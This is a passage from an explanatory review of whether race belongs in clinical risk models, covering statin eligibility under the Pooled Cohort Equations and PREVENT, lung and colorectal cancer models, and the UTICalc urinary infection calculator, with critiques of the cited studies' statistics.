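These gains are small because the threshold is the risk at which patients are indifferent to treatment. If there isn't enough treatment for everyone who would benefit, capacity sets the threshold instead, and people just below it can lose a lot. Coots and colleagues imagine that only people with a heart disease risk above 12%, about a quarter of the sample, can have statins. A Black patient with a true risk of 13% and a race-free estimate of 11% would miss out on statins and lose 5.5 percentage points of net benefit (13% − 7.5%). In this scenario, Black patients get 533 units of net benefit per 10,000 people under the race-free model and about 80 more under the race-aware model.

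When a treatment is scarce, better predictions also no longer help everyone. A White patient whose estimate falls from 12.5% to 11.5% when the model includes race loses a treatment worth 4 percentage points. The total benefit can still rise, because the treatment goes to someone at higher risk, but the decision has become polar in Paulus and Kent's sense. This example is hypothetical, because statins are not scarce in the United States. But donor organs are always scarce, and many states developed race-aware formulas to allocate scarce drugs during the COVID-19 pandemic.

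### How well the assumptions hold

Coots and colleagues assume that the race-aware models are accurate, which is doubtful for the Pooled Cohort Equations. *Estimation of Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease Risk* (2020) tested the equations on patients of the Veterans Affairs health system and found that they overestimated risk in both Black and White men and women. Compared with a model fitted to the veterans' own data, the equations wrongly put 18.6% of White men and 13.6% of Black men above the statin threshold. Leaving out race changed the recommendation for only 2% of people in Coots and colleagues' sample. Overestimation therefore seems to have misclassified many more men than removing race would. The difference in predicted risk between Black and White patients could also be wrong, and the estimated gain from using race depends on that difference.

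The assumption is even weaker for Asian and Hispanic people. The Pooled Cohort Equations have no versions for them, so doctors use the equations for White people. In the heart disease analysis, the "race-aware" estimate for an Asian patient is the same as the estimate for a White patient with the same inputs, so the analysis cannot show how much an accurate estimate would help Asian patients.

The calculation also assumes that the benefits and harms of statins are equal at a ten-year risk of 7.5%. According to a summary in Guideline Central's *AHA GUIDELINES Bundle (free trial)* (2026), trials found that the benefits exceed the harms once ten-year risk reaches 3%. If so, a patient with a true risk of 7.5% who doesn't receive statins loses 4.5 percentage points, rather than the zero the calculation assumes. The discrepancy is smaller in practice because the Pooled Cohort Equations overestimate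 risk, so the true risk at their 7.5% threshold is probably closer to 4%. Even so, the calculation may understate the benefit of including race in the risk score.

Coots and colleagues also assume that everyone with the disease benefits equally from the intervention. The people correctly recommended for treatment had nearly the same ages under both types of model, so this assumption does not seem to hide a tendency of race-free models to miss younger people, who have more years to gain. Differences in benefit between racial groups would matter more. If early detection helped one group twice as much as others, that group's risk threshold should be half as high, which only a race-aware rule could apply. The researchers do not estimate these differences, but they note that large ones would make race more valuable as a model input.

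Averaging out race may exaggerate the errors of race-free models, since developers can add inputs that carry some of the same information as race. Adding such inputs helped little with diabetes. In an earlier paper, Coots and colleagues added sex, waist size, family history, income, insurance and food security to age and BMI, and the race-free estimates still didn't match the observed rates in each group.

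### The argument for using race and the stigma objection

Even a small gain is a reason to use race if there are no objections to using it. The economist Charles Manski and his colleagues John Mullahy and Atheendar Venkataramani argue in *Using measures of race to make clinical predictions* (2023) that patients are better served by predictions that use every informative attribute, including race.

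Including race in a risk model can help every group. Suppose two equally large groups have risks of 6% and 10%, and treatment is worthwhile above 7.5%. A model without race estimates everyone's risk at 8%, so everyone is treated. A model with race puts only the second group above the threshold. That group is still treated, while the first avoids a net loss of 1.5 percentage points per person, the gap between its risk and the threshold. If the risks were 5% and 9%, the model without race would estimate 7% for everyone, and nobody would be treated. Including race would again lead to treatment for only the second group, whose members would each gain 1.5 points. This argument assumes that the estimates are accurate, that there is enough treatment for everyone, and that asking about race has no other effects.

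Critics of race-aware medicine dispute the last point. In Undark's *Medicine's Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments*, an opinion piece from May 2026, the physician LaShyra Nolen describes having to answer "Black, White, or other?" before the Pooled Cohort Equations would give a result. Doctors often had to guess, or ask without time to explain why it mattered. Nolen calls race a social and political category with no scientific basis, and argues that medicine filled the gap in understanding with racist ideas about Black people's bodies. Listing race beside cholesterol and blood pressure in a calculator can make it seem like the same kind of fact. Coots and colleagues also worry that this could reinforce belief in natural racial differences and further stigmatise already marginalised people.

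A risk calculator can include race without implying that race is biological. Race can improve a prediction because it stands in for exposure to racism, and some researchers defend its use for that reason. But patients see the question about race without the reasoning behind it, and a doctor who believes in biological race may treat the higher estimate as confirmation.

Coots and colleagues conclude that if using race reduces trust in medicine, the clinical gain may not justify it. In their figures, the race-free heart disease model has a benefit of at least 533 per 10,000 for Black patients, and using race adds at most 17. If the question about race put off enough Black patients to lose about 3% of the model's benefit, the gain from using race would disappear. They have no estimate of that loss. Race-free models could also damage trust if Black patients learned that a calculator underestimated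 their risk.

### Eligibility for lung cancer screening

Lung cancer screening can save a person's life only if the person would not soon die of something else. A model for choosing whom to screen therefore has to predict both death from lung cancer and death from other causes, and race affects both. *Methods for Using Race and Ethnicity in Prediction Models* (Landy, Gomez and colleagues, 2023) examines one such model, LYFS-CT. It combines predictions of death from lung cancer and death from any cause to estimate how many days of life a current or former smoker would gain from three annual CT scans, assuming that screening reduces the risk of dying of lung cancer by about 20% for five years. People who would gain at least 16.2 days are eligible.

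When the other inputs are equal, Black people die of lung cancer at a 48% higher rate than White people, and their overall death rate is 22% higher. The higher lung cancer death rate makes screening more valuable to them, but the higher overall death rate makes it less valuable. Both rates are lower for Asian and Hispanic people than for White people.

Landy and colleagues refitted both parts without race. They then compared predicted with observed deaths in national survey data and estimated eligibility among Americans aged 50 to 80 who had ever smoked. The ratios in the table are predicted deaths divided by observed deaths.

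| Group | Lung cancer deaths, with race → without | All deaths, with race → without | Change in eligibility without race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 0.80 → 1.22 | 0.91 → 1.14 | +73% |
| Black | 1.03 → 0.72 | 1.03 → 0.90 | −39% |
| Hispanic | 0.85 → 1.25 | 0.96 → 1.08 | +108% |

The AUC and the predictions for White people hardly changed. About 414,000 Black people would lose eligibility, while about 234,000 Hispanic and 68,000 Asian people would gain it. By the race-aware model's estimates, screening would have added an average of 18.5 days of life for the Black people who lost eligibility, compared with about 14 days for the Asian and Hispanic people who gained it.

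Those estimates assume that the race-aware model is right, and the evidence for that is reasonably good for Black people. The researchers fitted the lung cancer part of the model to a clinical trial and tested it on a separate survey, which is a harder test than the one the advanced breast cancer model passed. The survey recorded only 4 lung cancer deaths among Asian people and 31 among Hispanic people, so the figures for lung cancer deaths in those groups are very uncertain.

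Restoring race to the model creates a different fairness problem, because it can deny Black people screening on the basis of a shorter life expectancy that results partly from poorer access to care. Landy and colleagues propose a counterfactual eligibility rule. The model calculates a minority patient's life expectancy twice, once with the patient's own race and once as if the patient were White, and uses whichever gives the greater benefit from screening. The model still uses the patient's own race to predict lung cancer death. The rule would make 138,000 more Black people eligible, an increase of 13%, and nobody would lose eligibility.

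Eligibility depends on how the model handles race in each prediction. If the model also replaced race when predicting lung cancer death, no additional Black people would qualify, because treating them as White lowers their predicted risk of the disease and so their predicted benefit from screening. About 271,000 Asian and Hispanic people would become eligible, but they would gain only about 14 days of life each. Removing race only from the prediction of overall mortality would also increase Black eligibility by 13%, but it would cut Asian eligibility by 26% and Hispanic eligibility by 14%.

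The recommended counterfactual rule loses little efficiency because the people it adds are near the threshold. They would gain 15.5 days of life on average, only 0.7 below the cut-off. If 16.2 days is the break-even point, these shortfalls can be added up as in a net benefit calculation. Removing race entirely would then lose about 18 times as much life as the counterfactual rule, leaving aside any change among White people. However, the counterfactual rule treats people with the same predicted benefit differently, so a Black smoker who would gain 15.5 days may be eligible when a White smoker who would gain the same is not. Landy and colleagues accept this as a way to avoid penalising people for the effects of past discrimination.

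The online version of LYFS-CT now uses the counterfactual rule, but these figures are projections of what would happen if doctors relied on the model. The US Preventive Services Task Force bases its national screening recommendations only on age and smoking history. Because Black people tend to develop lung cancer at younger ages and after smoking less, its rule can miss many Black people who would benefit from screening.

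### From the Pooled Cohort Equations to PREVENT

American guidelines no longer use race to predict heart disease risk. The Pooled Cohort Equations, introduced in 2013, had separate formulas for Black women, Black men, White women and White men. In 2023 the American Heart Association released a replacement, PREVENT (Predicting Risk of Cardiovascular Disease Events), which leaves out race but keeps age and has separate equations for women and men. It adds kidney function and statin use, and an optional version includes a measure of deprivation based on the patient's postcode. PREVENT covers adults from age 30, rather than 40, and can estimate risk over 30 years as well as ten.

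PREVENT is better calibrated overall than the Pooled Cohort Equations. In *Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT risk score*, Mathew, Khan and colleagues (2025) compared the two models in 2.5 million veterans, 94% of them men. They measured the calibration slope, which shows how steeply observed risk rises with predicted risk. The ideal slope is 1, and a lower slope means that the model overestimates risk, especially for people with high predictions. The slope for heart attack and stroke was 1.15 for PREVENT and 0.51 for the Pooled Cohort Equations, with similar results across racial groups. The two models ranked patients by risk about equally well.

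PREVENT's better calibration doesn't show that removing race helped, because PREVENT also uses more inputs and newer data from millions more patients. Nolen writes that the science seems to have become more accurate once race was removed, but a fair test of whether the removal helped would compare versions of PREVENT with and without race.

*Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations* (Yan, Bacong and colleagues, 2025) found somewhat larger racial differences in 361,778 patients in Northern California. The table shows the results for heart attack and stroke.

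| Group | AUC | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 80% | 0.86 |
| Black | 76% | 1.21 |
| Hispanic | 78% | 1.03 |
| White | 76% | 1.08 |

PREVENT thus tends to underestimate risk for Black patients and overestimate it for Asian patients, as expected of a model that omits race. Its errors are much smaller than those of the Pooled Cohort Equations, which overestimated risk in every group. When Yan and colleagues included heart failure in the outcome, the slopes for Black and White patients were almost the same, at 1.16 and 1.18.

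Adding a single term for Asian patients would not solve the problem, because the slope was 1.01 for Asian Indian patients but 0.77 for Chinese patients and 0.71 for Filipino patients. *PREVENT Equation Performance in Asian and Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander* (2026) also found large differences among Asian groups. PREVENT predicted 39% more cardiovascular events than occurred in Korean patients but only 4% more in Southeast Asian patients. It predicted 14% fewer than occurred in Pacific Islanders, whom researchers often group with Asian people.

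A risk score's accuracy may depend as much on where patients receive care as on their race. *How Well Does the PREVENT Model Predict 10-Year ASCVD Risk* (American College of Cardiology, 2025) describes a study of 270,320 patients in four American health systems. The model's calibration varied widely between systems and between social groups. In *Performance of PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk in Electronic Health Record–Based Clinical Practice*, Hong (2026) found that the model modestly underestimated risk at Duke University's health system and performed consistently across subgroups.

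Statin treatment complicates these comparisons. A doctor deciding whether to prescribe a statin needs to know the patient's risk without one, but many patients in recent data take statins, which lower the observed rates of disease. According to Patient Care Online's *Pooled Cohort Equations vs PREVENT*, a study of nearly 194,000 adults found that PREVENT underestimated risk in people who did not take statins, and that the older Pooled Cohort Equations were closer. Treatment may therefore explain some of the older equations' apparent overestimation.

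Social information has so far been a weak substitute for race. *Prognostic value of PREVENT, PCE, and social determinants of health* (Downie, Joo and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,998 people in Baltimore, 56% of them Black. At the same PREVENT score, unemployed people were about three times as likely to die of cardiovascular disease as employed people, yet adding employment to the model only slightly improved how well it ranked people by risk. PREVENT ranked people better than the Pooled Cohort Equations did (AUC 77% against 71%). The study recorded only 55 cardiovascular deaths and did not test calibration, so it doesn't show whether PREVENT's predicted risks were accurate for Black participants.

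### Statin recommendations under the 2026 guideline

PREVENT's estimates are about 40% to 50% lower than those of the Pooled Cohort Equations. Using PREVENT with the old treatment thresholds would have made 14 to 17 million fewer American adults eligible for statins, according to two earlier analyses cited in *Statin Recommendations among US Adults with the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guidelines* (Diao, Buckley and colleagues, 2026). The American Heart Association, the American College of Cardiology and other societies lowered the thresholds when they adopted PREVENT in their March 2026 dyslipidemia guideline. The 2025 guideline on high blood pressure had already adopted PREVENT, according to *Bridging the Gap in Racial/Ethnic Disparities* (2026).

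Khan and Eaton summarise the new rules for people without cardiovascular disease in *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*. Doctors should recommend a statin when the ten-year risk is at least 5%. Between 3% and 5%, a statin is reasonable after a discussion with the patient. Below 3%, it is also reasonable for some people aged 30 to 59, if their 30-year risk is at least 10% or their LDL ("bad") cholesterol is 160–189 mg/dL.

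Diao and colleagues applied the old and new guidelines to a national survey of 24,199 adults aged 30 to 79. The first two columns of figures show the share of each group who take statins or for whom the guideline firmly recommends them. The last column shows the change when the share under each guideline also includes people for whom statins are only reasonable.

| Group | Firm recommendation, 2018 | Firm recommendation, 2026 | Change under broader criteria |
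|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 34.9% | 34.0% | +11.0 points |
| Black | 47.7% | 43.5% | +6.2 points |
| Hispanic | 34.6% | 33.6% | +12.1 points |
| White | 44.6% | 43.1% | +12.5 points |
| Men | 49.9% | 45.8% | +11.7 points |
| Women | 36.5% | 37.1% | +11.4 points |

Under the firm criteria, the number of adults taking or recommended statins would fall by 3.0 million. Switching to PREVENT at the old 7.5% threshold would remove 10.4 million, but lowering the threshold to 5% would restore 7.4 million. Under the broader criteria, the number would rise by 20.8 million, mostly because of the 30-year risk. The American College of Cardiology's *Long-Term ASCVD Risk Drives Expanded Statin Eligibility By 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline* (2026) reports a similar estimate of nearly 25 million from a separate analysis of people not yet taking cholesterol-lowering drugs. Diao and colleagues had no data to check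 the accuracy of the 30-year estimates.

Black adults lose the most under the firm criteria and gain the least under the broader ones. Diao and colleagues think removing race is a likely reason. The shares of Black and White adults with a firm recommendation are now almost equal, which brings the guideline closer to demographic parity. But Black adults die of cardiovascular disease at higher rates, and those who qualify for statins are already less likely to receive them.

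Whether the change harms Black patients depends on PREVENT's calibration. If Yan and colleagues' slope of 1.21 meant that true risk was 1.21 times the estimate, a Black patient with an estimated risk of 4.5% would have a true risk of about 5.4%. That is high enough for a firm recommendation to take statins, but under the guideline this patient would only get a discussion about them. If the benefits of statins begin to exceed the harms at a risk of 3%, a patient who declined them because the estimate seemed low would lose about 2.4 percentage points of net benefit. Nobody yet knows how many patients will decline for this reason, since these studies apply the new rules to survey data and do not follow people treated under them.

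Age affects eligibility far more than race does. Under the firm criteria, 4.7% of adults in their thirties and 94% of those aged 76 to 79 take statins or should be offered them. The figure for the oldest group was 60% under the 2018 guideline, which did not apply risk thresholds after age 75. But Diao and colleagues cite a combined analysis of 28 trials in which statins were less effective in people over 75, so a single risk threshold for all ages may overstate how much the oldest patients benefit.

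The guideline still takes ancestry into account. Epocrates' *New ACC/AHA dyslipidemia guideline shifts prevention earlier, endorses PREVENT risk model* (2026) lists "higher-risk ancestry" among the factors that doctors should consider for patients with a risk between 3% and 5%. A doctor can raise a patient's estimated risk because of ancestry, but PREVENT doesn't specify by how much. For uncertain cases, the guideline also suggests a scan for calcium in the coronary arteries, which looks for disease in the individual patient instead of inferring risk from a group.

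## Race in colorectal cancer and childhood infection models

Research on colorectal cancer has tested what race contributes when the other inputs stay the same, which the studies of PREVENT did not do. Developers can also replace race with clinical information, as they did in UTICalc, a calculator for urinary tract infections (UTIs) in young children.

### Recurrence of colorectal cancer

After colorectal cancer surgery, a patient's predicted risk of recurrence can help doctors decide how closely to monitor for it. Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023), in *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, studied 4,230 patients of Kaiser Permanente Southern California, a health insurer and hospital group. All had surgery for stage I to III cancer between 2008 and 2013. Within three years the cancer returned in 9.5% of White patients, 12.5% of Asian patients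 (including Pacific Islanders), 13.0% of Hispanic patients and 13.8% of Black patients.

The researchers compared four ways of handling race, using the same clinical inputs, such as the tumour's stage and whether the patient had chemotherapy. The first model was race-free. The second, a race-aware model, added race and let its effect vary with the stage of the cancer. The third let race change the effect of every input, and the fourth approach fitted a separate model for each racial group. The researchers tested each model on patients they had not used to fit it.

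The race-free model was very well calibrated overall, but its calibration slope for Black patients was 1.51. It overestimated risk for low-risk Black patients and underestimated it for high-risk Black patients. Adding race lowered their slope to 1.09. The two more complex approaches did worse, and both reduced the AUC for Asian and Hispanic patients from 72% to 68%, probably because the groups were small. Only about 60 Asian patients had a recurrence, so a separate model for them is likely to overfit, as Wang and colleagues warn.

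The table compares the race-free and race-aware models when a predicted risk of 5% or more counts as a reason for close monitoring. Each cell lists the race-free figure first.

| Group | Recurrences missed | False positive rate | PPV | Recurrence among people not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 10.0% → 1.6% | 64.4% → 81.9% | 16.3% → 14.4% | 4.0% → 1.3% |
| Black | 8.3% → 7.0% | 65.0% → 74.9% | 20.1% → 18.1% | 4.4% → 4.6% |
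| Hispanic | 12.0% → 9.2% | 70.0% → 75.7% | 16.9% → 16.3% | 6.4% → 6.1% |
| White | 3.1% → 7.9% | 69.1% → 64.1% | 13.0% → 13.3% | 1.2% → 2.4% |

Khor and colleagues conclude that including race made the model fairer by several measures, because the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups narrowed. But some gaps narrowed because the best-served group did worse. Black patients had the highest AUC under the race-free model, and including race lowered it from 79% to 76%. White patients had the smallest share of recurrences missed, and including race more than doubled that share.

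Most of these changes are also small compared with their uncertainty. The gap in missed recurrences fell from 8.9 percentage points (confidence interval about 5 to 17) to 7.6 (about 4 to 14). The clearest change was that the gap in false positive rates widened from 5.6 to 17.8 points.

### Net benefit by group

The researchers chose a threshold as low as 5% because missing a recurrence is much worse than doing an unnecessary test. At that threshold, one missed recurrence counts as much as 19 unnecessary interventions (0.95/0.05). The next table gives each strategy's net benefit as a share of what a perfect predictor would achieve.

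| Group | Race-free model | Race-aware model | Close monitoring for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 65.7% | 67.5% | 62.3% |
| Black | 72.5% | 70.9% | 70.5% |
| Hispanic | 65.2% | 66.2% | 67.5% |
| White | 62.7% | 60.4% | 50.5% |

By this measure, which counts one missed recurrence as much as 19 unnecessary interventions, including race helped Asian and Hispanic patients but hurt Black and White patients. Among Black patients, the race-aware model caught about one more recurrence but flagged about 47 more people whose cancer did not return. Among White patients, it spared about 100 people unnecessary monitoring but missed about ten more recurrences, which count as much as 190 unnecessary interventions. Among Asian patients, it caught about five more recurrences with 75 more false alarms, or 15 for each additional recurrence caught, which is below the limit of 19.

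If the race-aware model's risks were accurate, including race could not reduce net benefit on average. Either its risk estimates near 5% were inaccurate, or the losses are due to chance. Khor and colleagues give no confidence intervals for net benefit, and a result that depends on ten White patients and one Black patient could easily reverse in another sample, so the study is only weak evidence that including race made decisions worse for these two groups.

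For Hispanic patients, monitoring everyone closely would have been better than using either model. Under the race-free model, 6.4% of the Hispanic patients below the threshold had a recurrence, although the model had estimated each patient's risk at under 5%. Adding race reduced this only to 6.1%. These figures are imprecise too, but they suggest that neither model justifies monitoring Hispanic patients less closely.

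### Family history and the quality of records

Race can also improve a prediction by correcting for poor records. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 people, one Black and one White. In each group, 200 people have a family history of a cancer and a 10% risk of getting it, and the other 800 have a 2% risk. The groups are identical, except that medical records capture every White person's family history and only half of Black people's.

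| | People with a "yes" in their record | Their risk | People with a "no" in their record | Their risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 200 | 10% | 800 | 2.0% |
| Black | 100 | 10% | 900 | 2.9% |
| Both, as a race-free model sees them | 300 | 10% | 1,700 | 2.5% |

A recorded "no" is less reassuring for a Black person because it sometimes means that nobody asked. If doctors recommended screening at a risk of 2.7%, the race-free model would wrongly exclude 900 Black people. A race-aware model would include them, even though race has no link to the disease in this example.

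In *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) looked for this effect in 77,836 adults from the southeastern United States, 69% of them Black. Most joined through community health centres. Black participants were less likely than White participants to report a family history of colorectal cancer (5.9% against 8.4%) and more likely not to know their family history (7.2% against 4.4%), even though they developed the disease slightly more often.

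A reported family history raised the odds of colorectal cancer over the next ten years by 80% in White participants but only 2% in Black participants. A race-free model applied the same 26% increase to everyone with a family history. It underestimated Black participants' risk and overestimated White participants' risk. The race-aware model was better calibrated for both groups, though the overall AUC rose only from 60.6% to 61.3%. Black participants made up 66% of the half ranked at higher risk by the race-free model and 74% of the half ranked at higher risk by the race-aware one, so in this case removing race could reduce Black people's access to screening.

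Missing family histories probably explain only a small part of these results. In the example above, a "yes" means a 10% risk in both groups, because incomplete records change only what a "no" means. If Black participants had a family history as often as White participants did, and the difference between 8.4% and 5.9% were missing information, a "no" would carry about 2% more risk for Black participants. A "yes" would still raise their odds by about 76%. Even if they had a family history twice as often as White participants did, a "yes" would raise their odds by about 65%, far more than the 2% increase in the data.

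False "yes" entries could weaken the link much more, for example if people misremember which cancer a relative had. Zink and colleagues got similar results when they coded family history differently and when they added education, income and insurance to the model. They consider underreporting an important contributor, but also attribute Black participants' higher risk to differences in screening, access to care and environment.

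Whatever the cause, a correction fitted to these records may not suit a clinic that takes better family histories. To the extent that race makes up for missing information, it is a shortcut in the sense used earlier, and the race-aware model would overestimate Black patients' risk once the records improved. Asking every patient about their relatives would address the missing information directly.

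### Groups that an added attribute can harm

Including race or sex in a model can make predictions worse for some groups even when it makes them better on average. Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022), in *When Personalization Harms Performance*, propose two minimum conditions for using a group attribute. Every group should get predictions at least as accurate as it would from a model without the attribute, and no group should be able to get better predictions by claiming to be another group.

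An invented set of 101 patients shows how an ordinary model can fail. All the young men and older women have a disease, and none of the young women or older men do. A model without age or sex predicts that everyone is healthy and makes 50 errors. Adding one adjustment for being young and one for being female cuts the errors to 24, but all 24 are young women, whom the simpler model had classified correctly. Both adjustments raise the predicted risk, and young women get both because the model can only add the separate effects. The best possible model would treat young women as a separate group.

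Real data show the same pattern. One model screens 1,152 patients for sleep apnoea, a disorder that interrupts breathing during sleep. Adding age group and sex to the model reduced its overall error rate on the training data from 20.4% to 19.4%. The error rate fell from 38.1% to 26.8% among women under 30, but rose from 23.9% to 26.7% among men under 30 and from 19.3% to 21.9% among women over 60.

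Suriyakumar and colleagues used logistic regression, the most common type of clinical model, on six clinical datasets. In four datasets, adding the attributes in the usual way significantly increased the error rate of at least one group. In five, it significantly worsened some group's AUC or calibration. They tested four to six groups in each dataset at a lenient significance level of 10%, so some of these harms may be due to chance. Giving each combination of attributes its own adjustment, or each group its own model, fixed some problems and created others.

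Only one of their examples uses race, a model that predicts which intensive care patients with acute kidney injury will die. Adding race and sex lowered the error rate by 1.4 percentage points overall and by 8.1 points for White men, but raised it by 2.7 points for Black men and 1.9 points for men of other races. The paper's text gives a somewhat different range from its table. The test sample had only about 410 patients in six groups, and the model's error rate for Black women was 55.5%, worse than a coin toss. These results are too imprecise to show which groups would be harmed by adding race at another hospital.

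The researchers suggest using the simpler model for any group that the attribute harms. That may mean asking only some patients for their race, which could be hard to explain to them. But checking for harm requires training only one extra model, and without that check, an average improvement like the one in the kidney study would hide the harm.

### Replacing race in UTICalc

Doctors can't easily get a clean urine sample from a one-year-old with a fever, so they often insert a catheter into the bladder. The catheter is uncomfortable and can cause an infection, but a missed urinary tract infection can scar the kidneys or spread to the blood. A risk estimate helps doctors decide which children need the catheter.

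The American Academy of Pediatrics included race among the risk factors for urinary tract infection in its 2011 guideline, according to the editorial *Race and Urinary Tract Infections in Young Children With Fever* (2022). *Development and Validation of a Calculator for Estimating the Probability* (2018) describes UTICalc, which researchers in Pittsburgh built from the records of 2,070 children. The calculator used age, sex and circumcision, temperature, whether the fever had another likely source, and whether the child was Black. It recommended a catheter when it estimated a risk of 2% or more. In 2021 the Academy withdrew its guideline, explaining that race is a social category, not a biological one.

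*Reassessment of the Role of Race in Calculating the Risk* (2022) pooled earlier studies and found that the odds of a UTI were 2.4 times as high in non-Black children as in Black children. The odds were 4.8 times as high in the most reliable studies, so weak research methods do not seem to explain the link between race and UTIs. The researchers nevertheless replaced race in UTICalc with two clinical inputs, previous UTIs and a fever lasting at least 48 hours.

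Overall accuracy hardly changed. The original version had a sensitivity of about 95% and a specificity of 35%. The new version had 96% and 35% in the training data, and 97% and 32% in the validation data. *Diagnosing Urinary Tract Infection in Young Febrile Children in the Emergency Department* (Kinlin, Gravel and colleagues, 2026) later tested the new version on 2,561 children in Ottawa and Montreal and found a sensitivity of 96.4% and a specificity of 34.1%, but did not report results by race.

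The new inputs may replace little of the predictive information that race provided. In the Canadian study, 8% of children with a UTI had had one before, compared with 5% of those without a UTI, and 59% had a long fever, compared with 56%. The odds ratios are about 1.7 and 1.2, much weaker than those for race. Other inputs are far more informative. For example, 76% of children with a UTI had no other source of fever, compared with 17% of those without a UTI.

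UTICalc is therefore closer to removing race than to replacing it. To replace race, the new inputs would have to explain why infection rates differ between Black children and other children. *Disentangling Proxies of Demographic Adjustments in Clinical Equations* (2025) proposes a general method of searching for such inputs.

If the link with race is real and the new inputs don't capture it, the race-free version will send too many Black children for catheterisation. The odds ratio of 2.4 implies that when a non-Black child's risk is 2%, a Black child with the same symptoms has a risk of about 0.8%. Clay Smith, who summarised the 2022 review for the medical blog JournalFeed, quotes its prediction that testing of Black children would rise by 18% without finding more infections.

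Evidence from American children's hospitals also suggests that testing Black children less often did them little harm. *Racial differences in urine testing of febrile young children* found that doctors tested Black children and diagnosed them with UTIs less often than other children, but that this was not associated with more missed diagnoses or unplanned return visits. Among the children tested, 2.4% of Black and 3.3% of White children had a UTI. This gap is smaller than the one in the review, perhaps because doctors tested only the Black children they were most worried about.

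Since 2023, UTICalc has recommended testing only when the estimated risk of infection is above 5%, and a discussion with the parents when it is between 2% and 5%. This should reduce unnecessary catheterisation in all groups, but testing only above 5% would reduce sensitivity to 82%, according to Kinlin and colleagues. The doctors in their study, who did not rely on the calculator, tested 1,157 children and missed two infections, whereas using UTICalc with a 2% threshold would have meant testing 1,719 and missing four.

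### Expected utility and changed decisions

In *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models*, Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) ask whether removing race from UTICalc made outcomes, as well as predictions, fairer. They compared the original and race-free versions on 292 children from the validation data. Removing race reduced the gap in sensitivity between Black and other children from 44 to 14 percentage points, bringing the calculator much closer to equal opportunity. In *Measuring and Reducing Racial Bias in a Pediatric Urinary Tract Infection Model*, Anderson, Shaikh and Visweswaran (2024) had already found that no version of UTICalc could improve on every fairness measure at once.

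The researchers drew up a decision tree to study outcomes. A doctor chooses whether to use a catheter and then whether to give antibiotics, and the child either has an infection or does not. Each final outcome has a utility from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). Expected utility is the average of these values, weighted by their probabilities, and expected utility parity requires this average to be the same for both groups.

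Removing race lowered the average expected utility only from 0.9504 to 0.9499. The gap between the groups fell from 0.0151 to 0.0068, but this change was not statistically significant. The researchers conclude that fairer predictions did not produce fairer outcomes. However, removing race changed the recommendation for many children.

| Recommendation after removing race | Black children | Other children |
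|---|---|---|
| Catheter newly recommended | 27 | 8 |
| Catheter no longer recommended | 7 | 35 |
| No change | 78 | 137 |

The recommendation changed for 77 of the 292 children, about a quarter. Overall, 20 more Black children and 27 fewer other children would have a catheter. These changes have little effect on the average, partly because the researchers set up the decision tree so that both choices have equal utility at a risk of 2%, so changing a decision close to that threshold makes little difference, as in Coots and colleagues' study of statins.

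### Dollar costs as utilities

Anderson and colleagues base the utilities on medical bills. They assume $900 for a basic emergency visit, $1,300 for a visit with a catheter, about $24 for the catheter itself and $4 for antibiotics. They also assume that a child whose infection persists returns for another $900 visit. The utilities account for pain, kidney damage and blood infections only to the extent that the bills reflect them.

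The researchers convert each bill to a utility by taking its squared distance from a constant and rescaling the result. They chose the constant, $1,117.50, to make the tree agree with UTICalc's existing 2% threshold, so the tree cannot be used to check whether that threshold is right. The formula also, oddly, gives a healthy child who has a catheter a higher utility (1) than a healthy child who goes home without one (0.996), because the first child's bill of $1,324 is closer to $1,117.50 than the second child's bill of $900. That difference in utility is eight times as large as the measured effect of removing race.

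The utilities for missed infections have a similar problem. An infected child sent home without a test has a utility of about 0.64, but an infected child with a false-negative urine test has a utility of about 0.01, although both go untreated. The researchers also had to leave out the option of giving antibiotics without a test, because it came out best under every utility function they tried.

Expected utility also depends on the model's predicted risks, not on what happened to the children. If the model underestimates the risk of infection, the children's prospects look better than they are. By the paper's definition, Black children had higher expected utility under both versions, probably because their predicted risk was lower. Recalibrating the predictions did not change the main result, but it cannot correct the utilities.

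### Small samples and non-significant differences

The change in average utility was not significant, but this does not show that the two models are equally good. The change was −0.0005, with a standard deviation of 0.0013, so the data are compatible with anything from about −0.003 to +0.002. On the tree's scale, failing to test and treat an infected child lowers utility by about 0.26, so a fall of 0.003 would be equivalent to missing about 12 more infections per 1,000 children with a fever, of whom only about 70 have a UTI.

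The researchers estimated this uncertainty by repeatedly drawing samples of 100 children from their data. Samples of 292, the size of the full dataset, would have given standard deviations about 40% smaller. A sample of 100 includes about 38 Black children, few of whom are likely to have an infection, so the gap in sensitivity is very unstable, with a standard deviation of 34 percentage points for the original calculator. The 2018 paper reports that this calculator missed no infections, apparently in the same validation data, which is hard to reconcile with a sensitivity gap of 44 points.

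The published p-values don't fit the standard deviations either. The improvement in equal opportunity is two standard deviations from zero, which would normally give a p-value of about 0.05, but the paper reports less than 0.0001. The reduction in the utility gap is three standard deviations from zero, which would normally give about 0.002, but the paper reports 0.44. If the standard deviations are right, there is stronger evidence that removing race narrowed the utility gap than that it improved equal opportunity, which is the opposite of what the paper concludes.

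The changed recommendations are easier to interpret because they do not depend on the p-values. The validation data include each child's urine culture result, so the researchers could count the infections among the 27 Black children newly recommended for a catheter and among the 35 other children who no longer qualified for one. Those counts would show how many infections the race-free version finds or misses in each group, and how many extra catheterisations it takes to find them.

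## Race in kidney and lung function tests

The models in the previous sections estimate the chance that a person has or will get a disease, while kidney and lung function tests show how well an organ works. Doctors used race in the kidney equation to help convert a blood measurement into an estimate of kidney function, and in lung testing to help define a normal result.

Researchers can measure kidney function directly with a slower and more expensive test, so they can check how far off the equation is in each group. A lung test accurately measures how much air a patient breathes out, but it can't show how much that patient would breathe out if healthy.

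### Creatinine and the 1.159 multiplier

Doctors assess kidney function by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the volume of blood plasma the kidneys filter each minute, adjusted for body size. A healthy young adult has a GFR of about 100 millilitres per minute or more. A rate below 60 for at least three months counts as chronic kidney disease. Clinics measure GFR by injecting a substance that the kidneys remove and tracking how fast it leaves the blood or enters the urine.

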